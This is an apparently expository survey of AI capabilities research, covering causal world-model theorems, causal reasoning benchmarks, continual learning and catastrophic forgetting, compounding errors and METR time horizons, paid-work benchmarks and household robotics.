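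An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, raises two further objections. The first is that the agent is given a description of each change, while a real agent has to discover changes through its senses. Richens and Everitt answer that coping with a known change is easier than coping with an unknown one, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does. This is a good reply about causal knowledge, but it doesn't explain how an agent would notice the change. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) addresses that problem by studying what an agent's memory must contain when it has to infer the situation from experience.

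The post's other objection is that the theorem concerns behavior, while the term "world model" suggests something internal that the agent consults. An outsider can reconstruct a causal graph from the agent's choices even if the agent never uses one. This objection is correct and also applies to a second theorem, about agents that pursue many goals.

### A model from many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent in an unchanging environment with a finite number of states. The agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. A goal of depth *n* is a sequence of up to *n* steps to complete in order, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

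The theorem says how accurately one can then recover the environment's transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. If the true probability is *P*, the error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

This is about 0.075 for *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, and about 0.024 with goals ten times as deep. An agent that succeeds at long tasks, even if it often fails, must therefore have accurate information about its environment.

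This proof also uses the agent's choices. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door ten times, and each push has a 70 percent chance of opening it. We let the robot choose between two goals, that the door opens at most *r* times or that it opens more than *r* times, and we can tell from its first action which goal it chose. The chance of at most six openings is 35 percent, and the chance of at most seven is 62 percent. A perfect agent therefore switches from "more than *r*" to "at most *r*" when *r* reaches seven, and from this we can infer that each push has roughly a 70 percent chance of opening the door. More pushes would give a more accurate estimate.

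Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with the next step don't need such a model. A robot trying to open a door on its next push needs to know which action works best, but not how often it works. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly see.

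This kind of model contains less causal knowledge than the one in the 2024 theorem. If two features of the environment always change together, an agent can predict both without knowing which causes the other. That is enough to pursue new goals in a familiar environment, but if someone changes one of the features, the agent may need to know which one is the cause. Adapting to new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

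Even a giant table that listed the best action for every goal and every history would "contain" a world model under this theorem, because the transition probabilities could be calculated from it. Richens and colleagues accept that they haven't shown that an agent uses the model to plan. To find out, researchers have to examine the agent's internal workings. Richens and Everitt describe one such study, of a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions that couldn't have occurred in training. This is good evidence that the network used the representation to make its predictions, though a board game is a much simpler environment than a hospital.

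### Can language models recall causes?

Neither theorem establishes whether a particular language model has causal knowledge, because nobody has shown that any such model meets the theorems' assumptions. Researchers have tested language models directly, but their tests measure at least three different skills: recalling known causes, calculating from a given causal graph, and discovering causes by experiment.

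Language models are good at recall. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which variable in each pair causes the other. It chose correctly for about 97 percent of the pairs, more than any method that analyzed measurements of the variables. GPT-4 hadn't seen the measurements, so it must have relied on what it had learned from text.

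Matej Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots" in the same year. They argued that text contains many statements about causes, so a model can learn the correlations between these statements. On this view, a model that answers a causal question correctly is reciting a causal fact rather than inferring it. They also found that the models of the time did not recite such facts reliably.

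The argument explains well why models succeed with pairs of variables, but it is a less convincing reason to dismiss such knowledge, since people also learn most causal facts from others. Few people who know that smoking causes cancer have analyzed the evidence. A model could also learn methods of causal inference from text, not just facts, and a correct method would work on new cases. A better test must therefore use cases whose answers the model can't have read.

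*CausalFlip* (2026) argues that older benchmarks often fail this test because models can score well by relying on words that usually go together. It therefore includes questions with opposite causal structures. For instance, a model that always connects "exercise" with "health" in the same direction would answer wrongly when the structure was reversed.

### Calculating from a graph and from correlations

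*CLadder* (2023), by Zhijing Jin and colleagues, tested calculation with about 10,000 questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes a causal graph and some probabilities in ordinary language, and a program calculates the right answer. GPT-4 answered about 62 percent of these yes-or-no questions correctly. When the researchers told it to identify the graph, write the question in symbols and then calculate, it reached about 70 percent.

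Another 2023 benchmark from Jin's group, Corr2Cause, tests whether language models can tell which causal conclusions follow from a list of correlations. Suppose *A* and *B* are each correlated with *C* but not with each other, and there are no hidden variables. If *C* caused both *A* and *B*, or if the three formed a chain, *A* and *B* would normally be correlated too. So *A* and *B* must both be causes of *C*. The 17 models tested did little better than chance. Some scored very well after further training on such problems, but their scores fell sharply when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

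These results are three years old. Both benchmarks use probability and logic problems whose answers a program can check, and language models have since improved greatly at such problems. The scores are therefore weak evidence about what current models can do when the problem is stated clearly.

Extracting the problem from a longer text may be harder. *METER* (2026) tests all three levels using the same passages, and leaves out questions that models can answer without reading the passage. Irrelevant details easily distracted models that had to find causes in the text. On questions about interventions and counterfactuals, their answers often didn't follow from what the passage stated. One possible reason is that recall interferes with calculation. If a passage describes a town where umbrellas cause rain, a model, like a human reader, has to set aside the real relationship between umbrellas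 and rain.

### Discovering causes by experiment

Scientists and toddlers often have to discover causes that nobody has described to them. A language model learns to predict text that others produced, so it might not learn how to experiment. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). They trained agents to imitate an expert that first changed variables to find out what affected what, and then used the results to reach a goal. The agents never chose their own actions during training.

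When the agents could act at test time, they also experimented, and they found and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Language models could do something similar after reading a few examples of experiments with explanations. These results are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because the agents learned a *strategy* for finding causes from passive data, and their own experiments supplied the missing information about the new links.

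By 2026, leading models could infer causes well in small artificial worlds, such as the games of ARC-AGI-3. Experimenting is easy in these games because pressing a key takes little effort and its effect usually appears at once. A doctor testing whether a drug works may have to wait years for the result, allow for chance differences between patients, and consider whether the sickest patients dropped out of the trial. Newer benchmarks move toward these conditions. *ACED-Bench* (2026) examines how language-model agents gather causal evidence and act on it, and *CausalDS* (2026) examines causal reasoning in agents that analyze data.

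A test could separate causal discovery from recall by using an invented system whose variables have misleading names, so that prior knowledge suggests the wrong causes. Experimental results would be noisy, each experiment would use part of a fixed budget, and some of the data would be observational, with a hidden common cause. If a model chose informative experiments and predicted the effects of new actions as well as trained scientists with the same budget, it would be hard to argue that it was only repeating what it had read.

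## Learning after training

A language model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by experiment and retain nothing about the game in its next session. Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge and skill from experience after the main training, without losing earlier knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues listed this as long-term memory storage, for which GPT-5 scored zero. McGill University's lecture slides *Continual (Never-Ending) Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrast "learning as solving", which can stop once the learner has a solution, with "learning as endless adaptation".

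Several existing practices resemble continual learning. Suppose an assistant edits a newsletter, and the owner keeps removing its semicolons.

- A long context window lets the model process a lot of text at once. If all the corrections fit in the window, the model can follow them, but their effect disappears when the text does, because the network's parameters haven't changed.
- Stored notes last longer. The assistant can save "no semicolons" and reread it next month, but this works only for lessons that someone has put into words, and only if the system looks them up.
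- Periodic retraining does change the parameters. But the developer does it, usually months later, and every user gets the same new model.

With continual learning in the strict sense, the corrections would change the network, and the assistant would no longer need a note to avoid semicolons. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines continual learning more broadly as becoming more competent as the world changes, by any mechanism, including notes. The broader definition is more useful for judging a product, but meeting the strict one is the hard technical problem.

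### Catastrophic forgetting

Neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they train on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network has one parameter, *w*, and its loss is (*w* − 1)² on task A and (*w* + 1)² on task B. Training on A moves *w* to 1, where A's loss is zero. Training on B then moves *w* to −1, where B's loss is zero and A's is (−1 − 1)² = 4. B's loss doesn't depend on how well the network does A, so training on B alone can't preserve the network's performance on A.

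One remedy is to add a penalty of strength *k* for leaving A's solution. Training on B then minimizes

(*w* + 1)² + *k*(*w* − 1)².

The slope of this expression is 2(*w* + 1) + 2*k*(*w* − 1), which is zero at *w* = (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1).

| Penalty *k* | Final *w* | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 |

Every positive *k* gives a compromise that solves neither task. Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, does no better here. With equal numbers of examples from A and B, it gives the same result as *k* = 1.

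A second parameter changes this. Let the network's output be *w* on task A and *w* + *v* on task B, so that *w* = 1 and *v* = −2 solve both. Ordinary training on B still misses this solution. It starts from *w* = 1 and *v* = 0, and since both parameters affect B's loss equally, it lowers both by 1. B's loss is then zero, but *w* is 0 and A's loss has risen to 1. Any of three changes to the training would find the right answer:

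- Freeze *w* and train only the added parameter, *v*.
- Replay examples of A, so that training minimizes both losses together.
- Penalize changes to *w* but not to *v*, because A doesn't depend on *v*. A method called elastic weight consolidation does this for whole networks, with larger penalties for parameters that mattered more to earlier tasks.

Each method has a drawback as tasks accumulate. Adding parameters makes the network grow, and penalties leave fewer and fewer parameters free to change. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that replay requires a growing collection of old examples.

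According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), models also forget less when they train on their own outputs, as in reinforcement learning, than when they train on text from elsewhere, which changes their behavior more. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that supervised training on mathematics halved a model's score on logic puzzles, while reinforcement learning did not.

### Loss of plasticity

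A network that trains for long enough can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, using thousands of small tasks made from ImageNet photographs. A network might learn to tell cats from houses in one task and stop signs from school buses in the next. For each task, the researchers trained the network with 250 passes through 1,200 images, then tested it on 200 new ones.

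Scores fell on later pairs even though these were no harder than earlier ones. Forgetting could not explain the drop, because each test came right after the training for it. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports 89 percent correct on an early task and 77 percent on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear network achieves. A new network would have done better on the 2,000th task than the one trained on all the tasks before it.

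In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues gave a network five classes of images, then ten, and so on up to 100, and kept training it on the old classes along with the new ones. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes its advantage disappeared, and by the end its accuracy was 5 percent lower.

The effect was stronger in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant got better at walking over about 3 million steps. Its performance then collapsed, although its surroundings had not changed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time.

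The network's units are part of the explanation. In the most common design, a unit adds up its inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. If the total is negative for every example, small changes to the unit's incoming weights have no effect on the loss, so gradient descent doesn't change them and the unit stays dormant. Dohare and colleagues found that many units had become dormant and others nearly identical. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) supports this account with evidence that deep linear networks, whose units have no such cutoff, keep their plasticity. However, deep linear networks can't replace standard ones because they can only learn linear relationships.

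Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a step to ordinary training that recycles the least useful units:

1. After each update, recalculate every unit's utility as *u* ← 0.99*u* + 0.01 × |*h*| × Σ|*w*|, where *h* is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. A unit that rarely produces much output, or whose output the next layer barely uses, ends up with a low utility.
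2. Exempt recently replaced units, for example for 1,000 updates, because they start with a utility of zero.
3. From time to time, replace the least useful of the others. Give it random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement doesn't immediately change what the network does.

Units are rarely replaced. In the experiment with 100 classes, the rate was 10⁻⁵ per unit per update, or about one replacement every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units. This was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. A much older technique, which pulls all weights toward zero, also worked well on the ImageNet tasks.

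These networks were small, because a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much. Dohare and colleagues also say that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks. A language model trained in a few big rounds may therefore never lose plasticity, while one that learned from every conversation for years might.

### Updating a small part of the network

Lin and colleagues tried to prevent forgetting by changing very few parameters at a time. They replaced one layer of a language model with a table of a million memory slots, of which the model reads only about a hundred for each word or piece of a word. To teach it a new fact, they trained only the 500 slots with the highest values of

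(slot's share of all reads) × log((*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1)),

where *N* is a number of batches of ordinary text, here 1,000, and *n* is how many of those batches also used the slot. A slot with 1 percent of the reads that appears in only nine of the 1,000 batches scores 0.01 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.046. A slot with 2 percent of the reads that appears in every batch scores zero. It probably does something general, such as keeping track of grammar, so training leaves it alone.

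Lin and colleagues then taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and tested it on other questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89 percent when they trained all the parameters, and by 71 percent with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added parameters. With the sparse method, the score fell by 11 percent, and the model learned the new facts at least as well.

Other studies have confirmed that sparse memory finetuning causes little forgetting more clearly than they have confirmed that it learns well. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added memory slots to a smaller model after pretraining and trained it on medical exam questions. It improved by only 2.5 points, less than with LoRA or full finetuning, but its scores on two tests of older knowledge stayed within about a point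 of their earlier values. Lin and colleagues' model had memory slots from the start, which may explain some of the difference in results. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports fast learning of trivia with little forgetting, but also a trade-off between learning and forgetting that varies by task.

Another approach lets different parts of a network change at different speeds. In Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues proposed in 2025, some parts update often and pick up recent information, while others update rarely and hold older knowledge. This slows forgetting, but even a rarely updated parameter will drift if new data keep pushing it in the same direction.

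### Different changes need different methods

A person who learns on the job has to pick up new skills, replace outdated facts and notice slow trends. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested eight methods on all three, using the small language model Qwen3-8B, and none did well on everything.

For new skills, the model was trained on tool use, then finance, then biology. A method called GEPA, which rewrites the model's standing instructions without changing its parameters, raised the finance score by almost 40 percent. Nearly all of that gain disappeared after the instructions were rewritten for biology, so forgetting can happen even when the parameters stay the same. The best results came from SDFT, which trains the model on new examples while pushing its outputs toward those of its previous version. SDFT was the only method that left the model at or above its starting level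 in all three subjects.

That pull became a weakness when facts changed. The model was trained on the differences between monthly copies of Wikipedia. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, apparently because the model blended old beliefs with new ones. GEPA learned the most new facts but also lost some old ones. Reinforcement learning learned less but avoided the trade-off.

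Reinforcement learning did badly on the third kind of change, where the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. The rewards were mostly noise, so the training often reinforced wrong answers. SDFT scored about 62 percent on later years, but by then few later years were left to test, and the score may partly reflect a good year for shares.

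The comparison also included In-place TTT, a form of training during use that adjusts some of the model's parameters while it reads an input, then resets them before the next one. It barely changed the model's scores on any of the tests, as one would expect, since no changes carry over from one input to the next.

### Do notes and long contexts work?

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) built *Continual Learning Bench* to measure how much AI systems improve with experience. The benchmark allows any method of learning, but their first tests covered only systems whose parameters stay fixed. In one of its six tasks, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing names, and scores higher the fewer searches it needs. A system that remembers what the names mean should need fewer searches as it goes. Halfway through, some of the names change, so the system also has to discard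 what it learned about them.

A strong model might do well without learning anything, so each system also attempts every question with no memory of the others. Its gain is

(score with memory − score without memory)/(maximum score − score without memory).

If a system scores 0.55 with memory and 0.40 without it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60 = 25 percent. The best system achieved about that gain.

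| What the system keeps | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| A condensed history (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| Memories that software extracts (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| The full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| A list of lessons (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
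| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than systems designed to manage memory. It did beat notes and lists of lessons, but Mem0 did as well with the same model, and the differences among the top results are within the margin of error. The tasks also favored keeping everything because each had only tens of problems. A year of office work would be too long to keep in full.

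The errors are more informative than the ranking. Systems often formed a mistaken belief early and kept it despite feedback that their answers were wrong. A longer context window would not fix this. Newer models may do better, since the models in the table date from early 2026 and leading models have improved a great deal since then.

### What deployed systems do

Developers typically freeze a language model's parameters before release. Anything the system learns afterwards is stored outside the network, in the conversation or in saved notes. The programming agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex automatically condense conversations that grow too long. The network itself changes when the developer trains a new version. Dohare and colleagues say that retraining a large language model from scratch may cost millions of dollars each time.

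Besides forgetting, inefficiency is an obstacle to giving each user a model that keeps learning. A server can process many people's requests together because they all use the same parameters, but a personal model would have to run alone. Dwarkesh Patel estimated on his podcast that this could make computing more than 100 times less efficient for a single user, though a large company could share one model among its employees. A start-up called Engram is pursuing this shared approach. Its founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, who led the work on sparse memory, explain in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that they want to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's parameters.

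Continual learning is closer to practical use in narrow systems. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used five years of data from the manufacturer Bosch to test programs that predict when machines need maintenance. The programs had to handle 25 product configurations that arrived over time, and storing all the old sensor data is often impractical in such factories. Continual-learning methods lowered cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with alternatives such as a separate model for each configuration.

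### Does an agent have to keep learning?

According to *Winter Is Over for Continual Learning* (2026), interest in continual learning faded when language models seemed to make it unnecessary, and returned when developers began using the models as agents. Researchers now disagree about whether agents need continual learning in the strict sense.

Sutton and Khurram Javed, a former student of his, think they do, and have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue for the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation and needs constant updating. Sutton even objects to the name "continual learning", because he thinks "all learning is continual". His talk *The Oak Architecture* proposes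 a design in which every component keeps learning and each parameter has its own learning speed, which the system also learns.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) addresses whether a bigger network could eventually hold everything an agent needs. It describes a setting in which the agent is part of the environment and is therefore limited whatever its capacity. This is a good argument that an agent must adapt, but it doesn't show that the adaptation has to happen in the parameters, since a system that rewrites its notes is also adapting.

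Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, but the 2024 experiments don't establish that. They either tested a network only on its newest task or kept training it on the old classes, so they measured its ability to learn and not whether it retained what it had learned before.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took the opposite view on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He thought that pretraining, reinforcement learning and a long context "may just be enough" for AI that performs like a "country of geniuses in a data center". He argued that a new programmer may need six months to learn a company's code, while a model can read it into its context. He considered lengthening the context an engineering problem. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, similarly calls continual learning "a systems problem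 rather than a learning problem" and says better context management should largely solve it.

Patel objected that programming is a special case because much of what a programmer needs to know is already in the code. His video editors, by contrast, spend months learning his and his audience's tastes, which nobody has written down. He had also heard that models get worse at using very long contexts, which Amodei attributed partly to training them on shorter ones.

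A record of six months of full-time work would be long, but not absurdly so. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs about 67 hours to read a million words. Six months of work is roughly 1,000 hours, so the record could run to 15 million words, and far more data if it included video. Even if the record fit, a model might not be able to learn an editor's judgment from it.

If Sutton and Javed are right, a system with frozen parameters should improve at a new job at first, as its notes cover the basics, and then level off, however much text it can hold. It should fall further behind people as its training data goes out of date, above all in skills that are hard to put into words. If Amodei and Lambert are right, it should keep improving as contexts grow and note-keeping gets better. Amodei guessed that within one to three years an AI would match a human video editor with six months on the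 job. But he also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning itself within a year or two, so one would need to know whether such an editor's parameters had changed on the job before treating it as evidence for either view.

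## Acting over long periods and in the physical world

A job that takes months consists of thousands of steps, many of which depend on earlier ones, so a machine that does each step well can still fail at the whole job. Physical work adds another difficulty because some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone.

### How small errors add up

Even a small chance of error at each step can make a long task likely to fail, a problem researchers call compounding error. Suppose an AI system is organizing a conference in 100 steps, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, the chance that it gets all of them right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, the chance is 90 percent.

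More generally, if the accuracy per step is *p*, the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to *s* is

*H* = ln *s*/ln *p*.

| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3 |
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that tests of short tasks understate progress. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent barely changes the score on a test of single questions, but it makes it feasible to complete tasks ten times as long.

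A system can raise the share of steps it gets right from 99 to 99.9 percent by making fewer mistakes or by catching and repairing them. If it makes a mistake in one step out of 100 and then repairs nine mistakes in ten, the share of steps left wrong is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, the same as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes. Catching mistakes may be easier than avoiding them. For example, it takes little skill to notice that two speakers are booked into the same room at the same time.

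In practice, errors often aren't independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested models that were given the plan and the facts they needed and only had to carry out the steps. Their accuracy fell as the task went on, and mistakes already in the text they were working from made further mistakes more likely. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect. A system may also repeat a mistake when it checks its work. If it has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, rereading its answer won't reveal the error, but looking up the capital will.

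### Plans with several levels

In hierarchical planning, a system breaks a goal into subgoals, and those into smaller ones, until it can carry out each one directly. "Hold a conference" might become "book a venue", "invite speakers" and "arrange meals", and "book a venue" might become a series of emails.

Dividing a task into subgoals makes it much easier to find a plan. With ten possible actions at each of 12 steps, there are 10¹² possible sequences. If the system knows three subgoals that lie four steps apart, it can search each stretch separately, which leaves 3 × 10⁴ = 30,000 sequences. The saving depends on choosing good subgoals. For example, a conference organizer who books the venue before asking how many people will come may have to start again.

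Subgoals also let a system check for errors along the way. Suppose the 100 steps fall into ten blocks of ten, and the system can tell at the end of each block whether it worked. At 99 percent per step, a block succeeds 90.4 percent of the time. If the system repeats a failed block once, the block's chance of success rises to 99.1 percent, and the chance for the whole task rises from 37 to 91 percent. The repeats add about ten steps on average. If the system could check only at the end, and repeated the whole task once after a failure, it would need about 63 extra steps on average and succeed only 60 percent of the time.

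*LEAD* (2026) found that language models needed to split long puzzles into parts to solve them reliably, and that models often failed because they carried out the steps wrongly, not because they couldn't plan. But splitting a puzzle too far can be a problem, because if the system handles each part without seeing the rest, later steps can't reveal earlier mistakes.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate, where length is the time the task takes a human.

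METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each task to the AI model six times and fits a curve to the results. One can write the curve as

P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 40 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time at ten-hour tasks. By the same curve, it succeeds 99 percent of the time only at tasks of about 24 minutes. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

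METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the AI works, since AI is usually several times faster than people at tasks it completes. A model with a two-hour horizon can also do much better on some two-hour tasks than on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips caused most failures, mixed results would be far more common, so many of the failures must come from something particular to the task that the model can't do.

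The horizon grew quickly in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the best model would be at 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update found that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months.

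### What the horizon leaves out

The figures for the longest tasks are uncertain. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because it could already do most of the tasks. When METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but most of the human times for those tasks are also estimates.

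The trend is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but that a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. The doublings may not all be equally hard, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

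A more serious criticism is that ordinary work differs from METR's tasks, which are self-contained and mostly have answers a program can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At 80 percent reliability, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates that convert the same models' general benchmark scores into METR horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

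Part of that gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR's testers know no more about a task than a new contractor would. If a change takes a newcomer two hours but an employee who knows the code ten minutes, the same success counts as two hours by METR's measure and ten minutes by the employee's. But this can't explain the whole gap. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People were still catching errors that the models had missed.

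METR's November tests suggest that models are also weak at judgment. Its researchers asked models to design new evaluations of AI and considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Claude Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are too few judgment tasks like these to say how fast models are improving at them.

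### Complete paid jobs

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on 240 freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Scale AI, the typical project took about 11.5 hours and paid $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

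The best agent's rate was 2.5 percent when the index began in 2025. The Decoder reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, about twice the rate of the next model. Developers have released stronger models since.

How well a model performs depends greatly on the kind of work. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, but completed only about 4 percent of these projects, half of which took a professional less than 11.5 hours. Many of them require a drawing, a 3D model or a video that looks right, which a program can't easily check. Even a perfect score would not show that AI could replace the freelancers. As *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out, such projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, while much of a job consists of working out what needs doing. Hong (2026) reports in *How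 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including those two, on its own everyday work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer play checkers or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but hard or impossible to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This is now called Moravec's paradox.

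Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve how animals sense and move, since those that did it badly left fewer descendants. It has had little time to improve abstract reasoning, which may be less than 100,000 years old. People find walking easy because they do it so well that they don't notice the work involved, but they struggle with algebra because they have to use abilities that evolved for other purposes.

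If the explanation is right, machines should master the abilities that evolved earliest last. This fits the contrast between a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis and robots that struggle with laundry. It fits vision less well, because object recognition evolved long before language, yet programs could label photographs well years before they could write a coherent essay. The paradox also depends partly on which tasks people compare. People don't find it paradoxical that computers store numbers easily, or that neither humans nor machines can forecast the weather a year ahead.

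A rival explanation is a shortage of training data. The internet contains enormous amounts of text and many labeled photographs, but very few records of the forces a hand applies while buttoning a shirt. If this is the main obstacle, robots should improve quickly once someone collects such records.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Robots did improve in 2025. The start-up Physical Intelligence built π0.5, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Its training data included about 400 hours of a wheeled robot doing chores in roughly 100 homes. Most of the rest came from other robots and from images and text on the web. In homes it had never seen, the robot could put dishes in a sink or tidy a bedroom, though it made mistakes. Performance rose with the number of homes in the training data, and with about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well as one trained on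 data from the test home.

Long chores remained difficult. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation, and the winning entry, built on π0.5, scored 26 percent, including partial credit for unfinished tasks.

Long tasks are difficult partly because errors compound. A robot that learns by imitating people mostly sees tasks going well. If it reaches slightly too far, it ends up in a position that no demonstration covered, so its next movement is likely to be worse. Suppose it slips with probability 0.001 at each of 100 steps. If it recovers at once, it will make 0.1 bad movements on average. If it never recovers, every movement after the slip is also bad, and the average rises to about five.

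Practice helps with this because the robot encounters its own mistakes. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence trained a newer model, π*0.6, on its own attempts and on corrections from people who took over when it went wrong. This roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

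### Can machines tell what is physically possible?

A robot that understood that objects are solid and don't vanish would have less to learn from practice. Psychologists test babies for this understanding by showing them an impossible event, such as a toy disappearing behind a screen, and measuring whether they look at it longer than at a possible one. *IntPhys 2* (2025), by Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta, applies the idea to AI with pairs of computer-generated videos, one possible and one not. The videos test whether an AI expects objects to keep existing, keep their properties, move along continuous paths, and not pass through each other.

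Researchers test a model that predicts video by measuring how far each video departs from the model's prediction, and the impossible video should depart further. For language models that accept video, they ask a question instead. People were right almost every time, while most models did little better than the 50 percent expected by chance. These results are from June 2025, so current models may do better.

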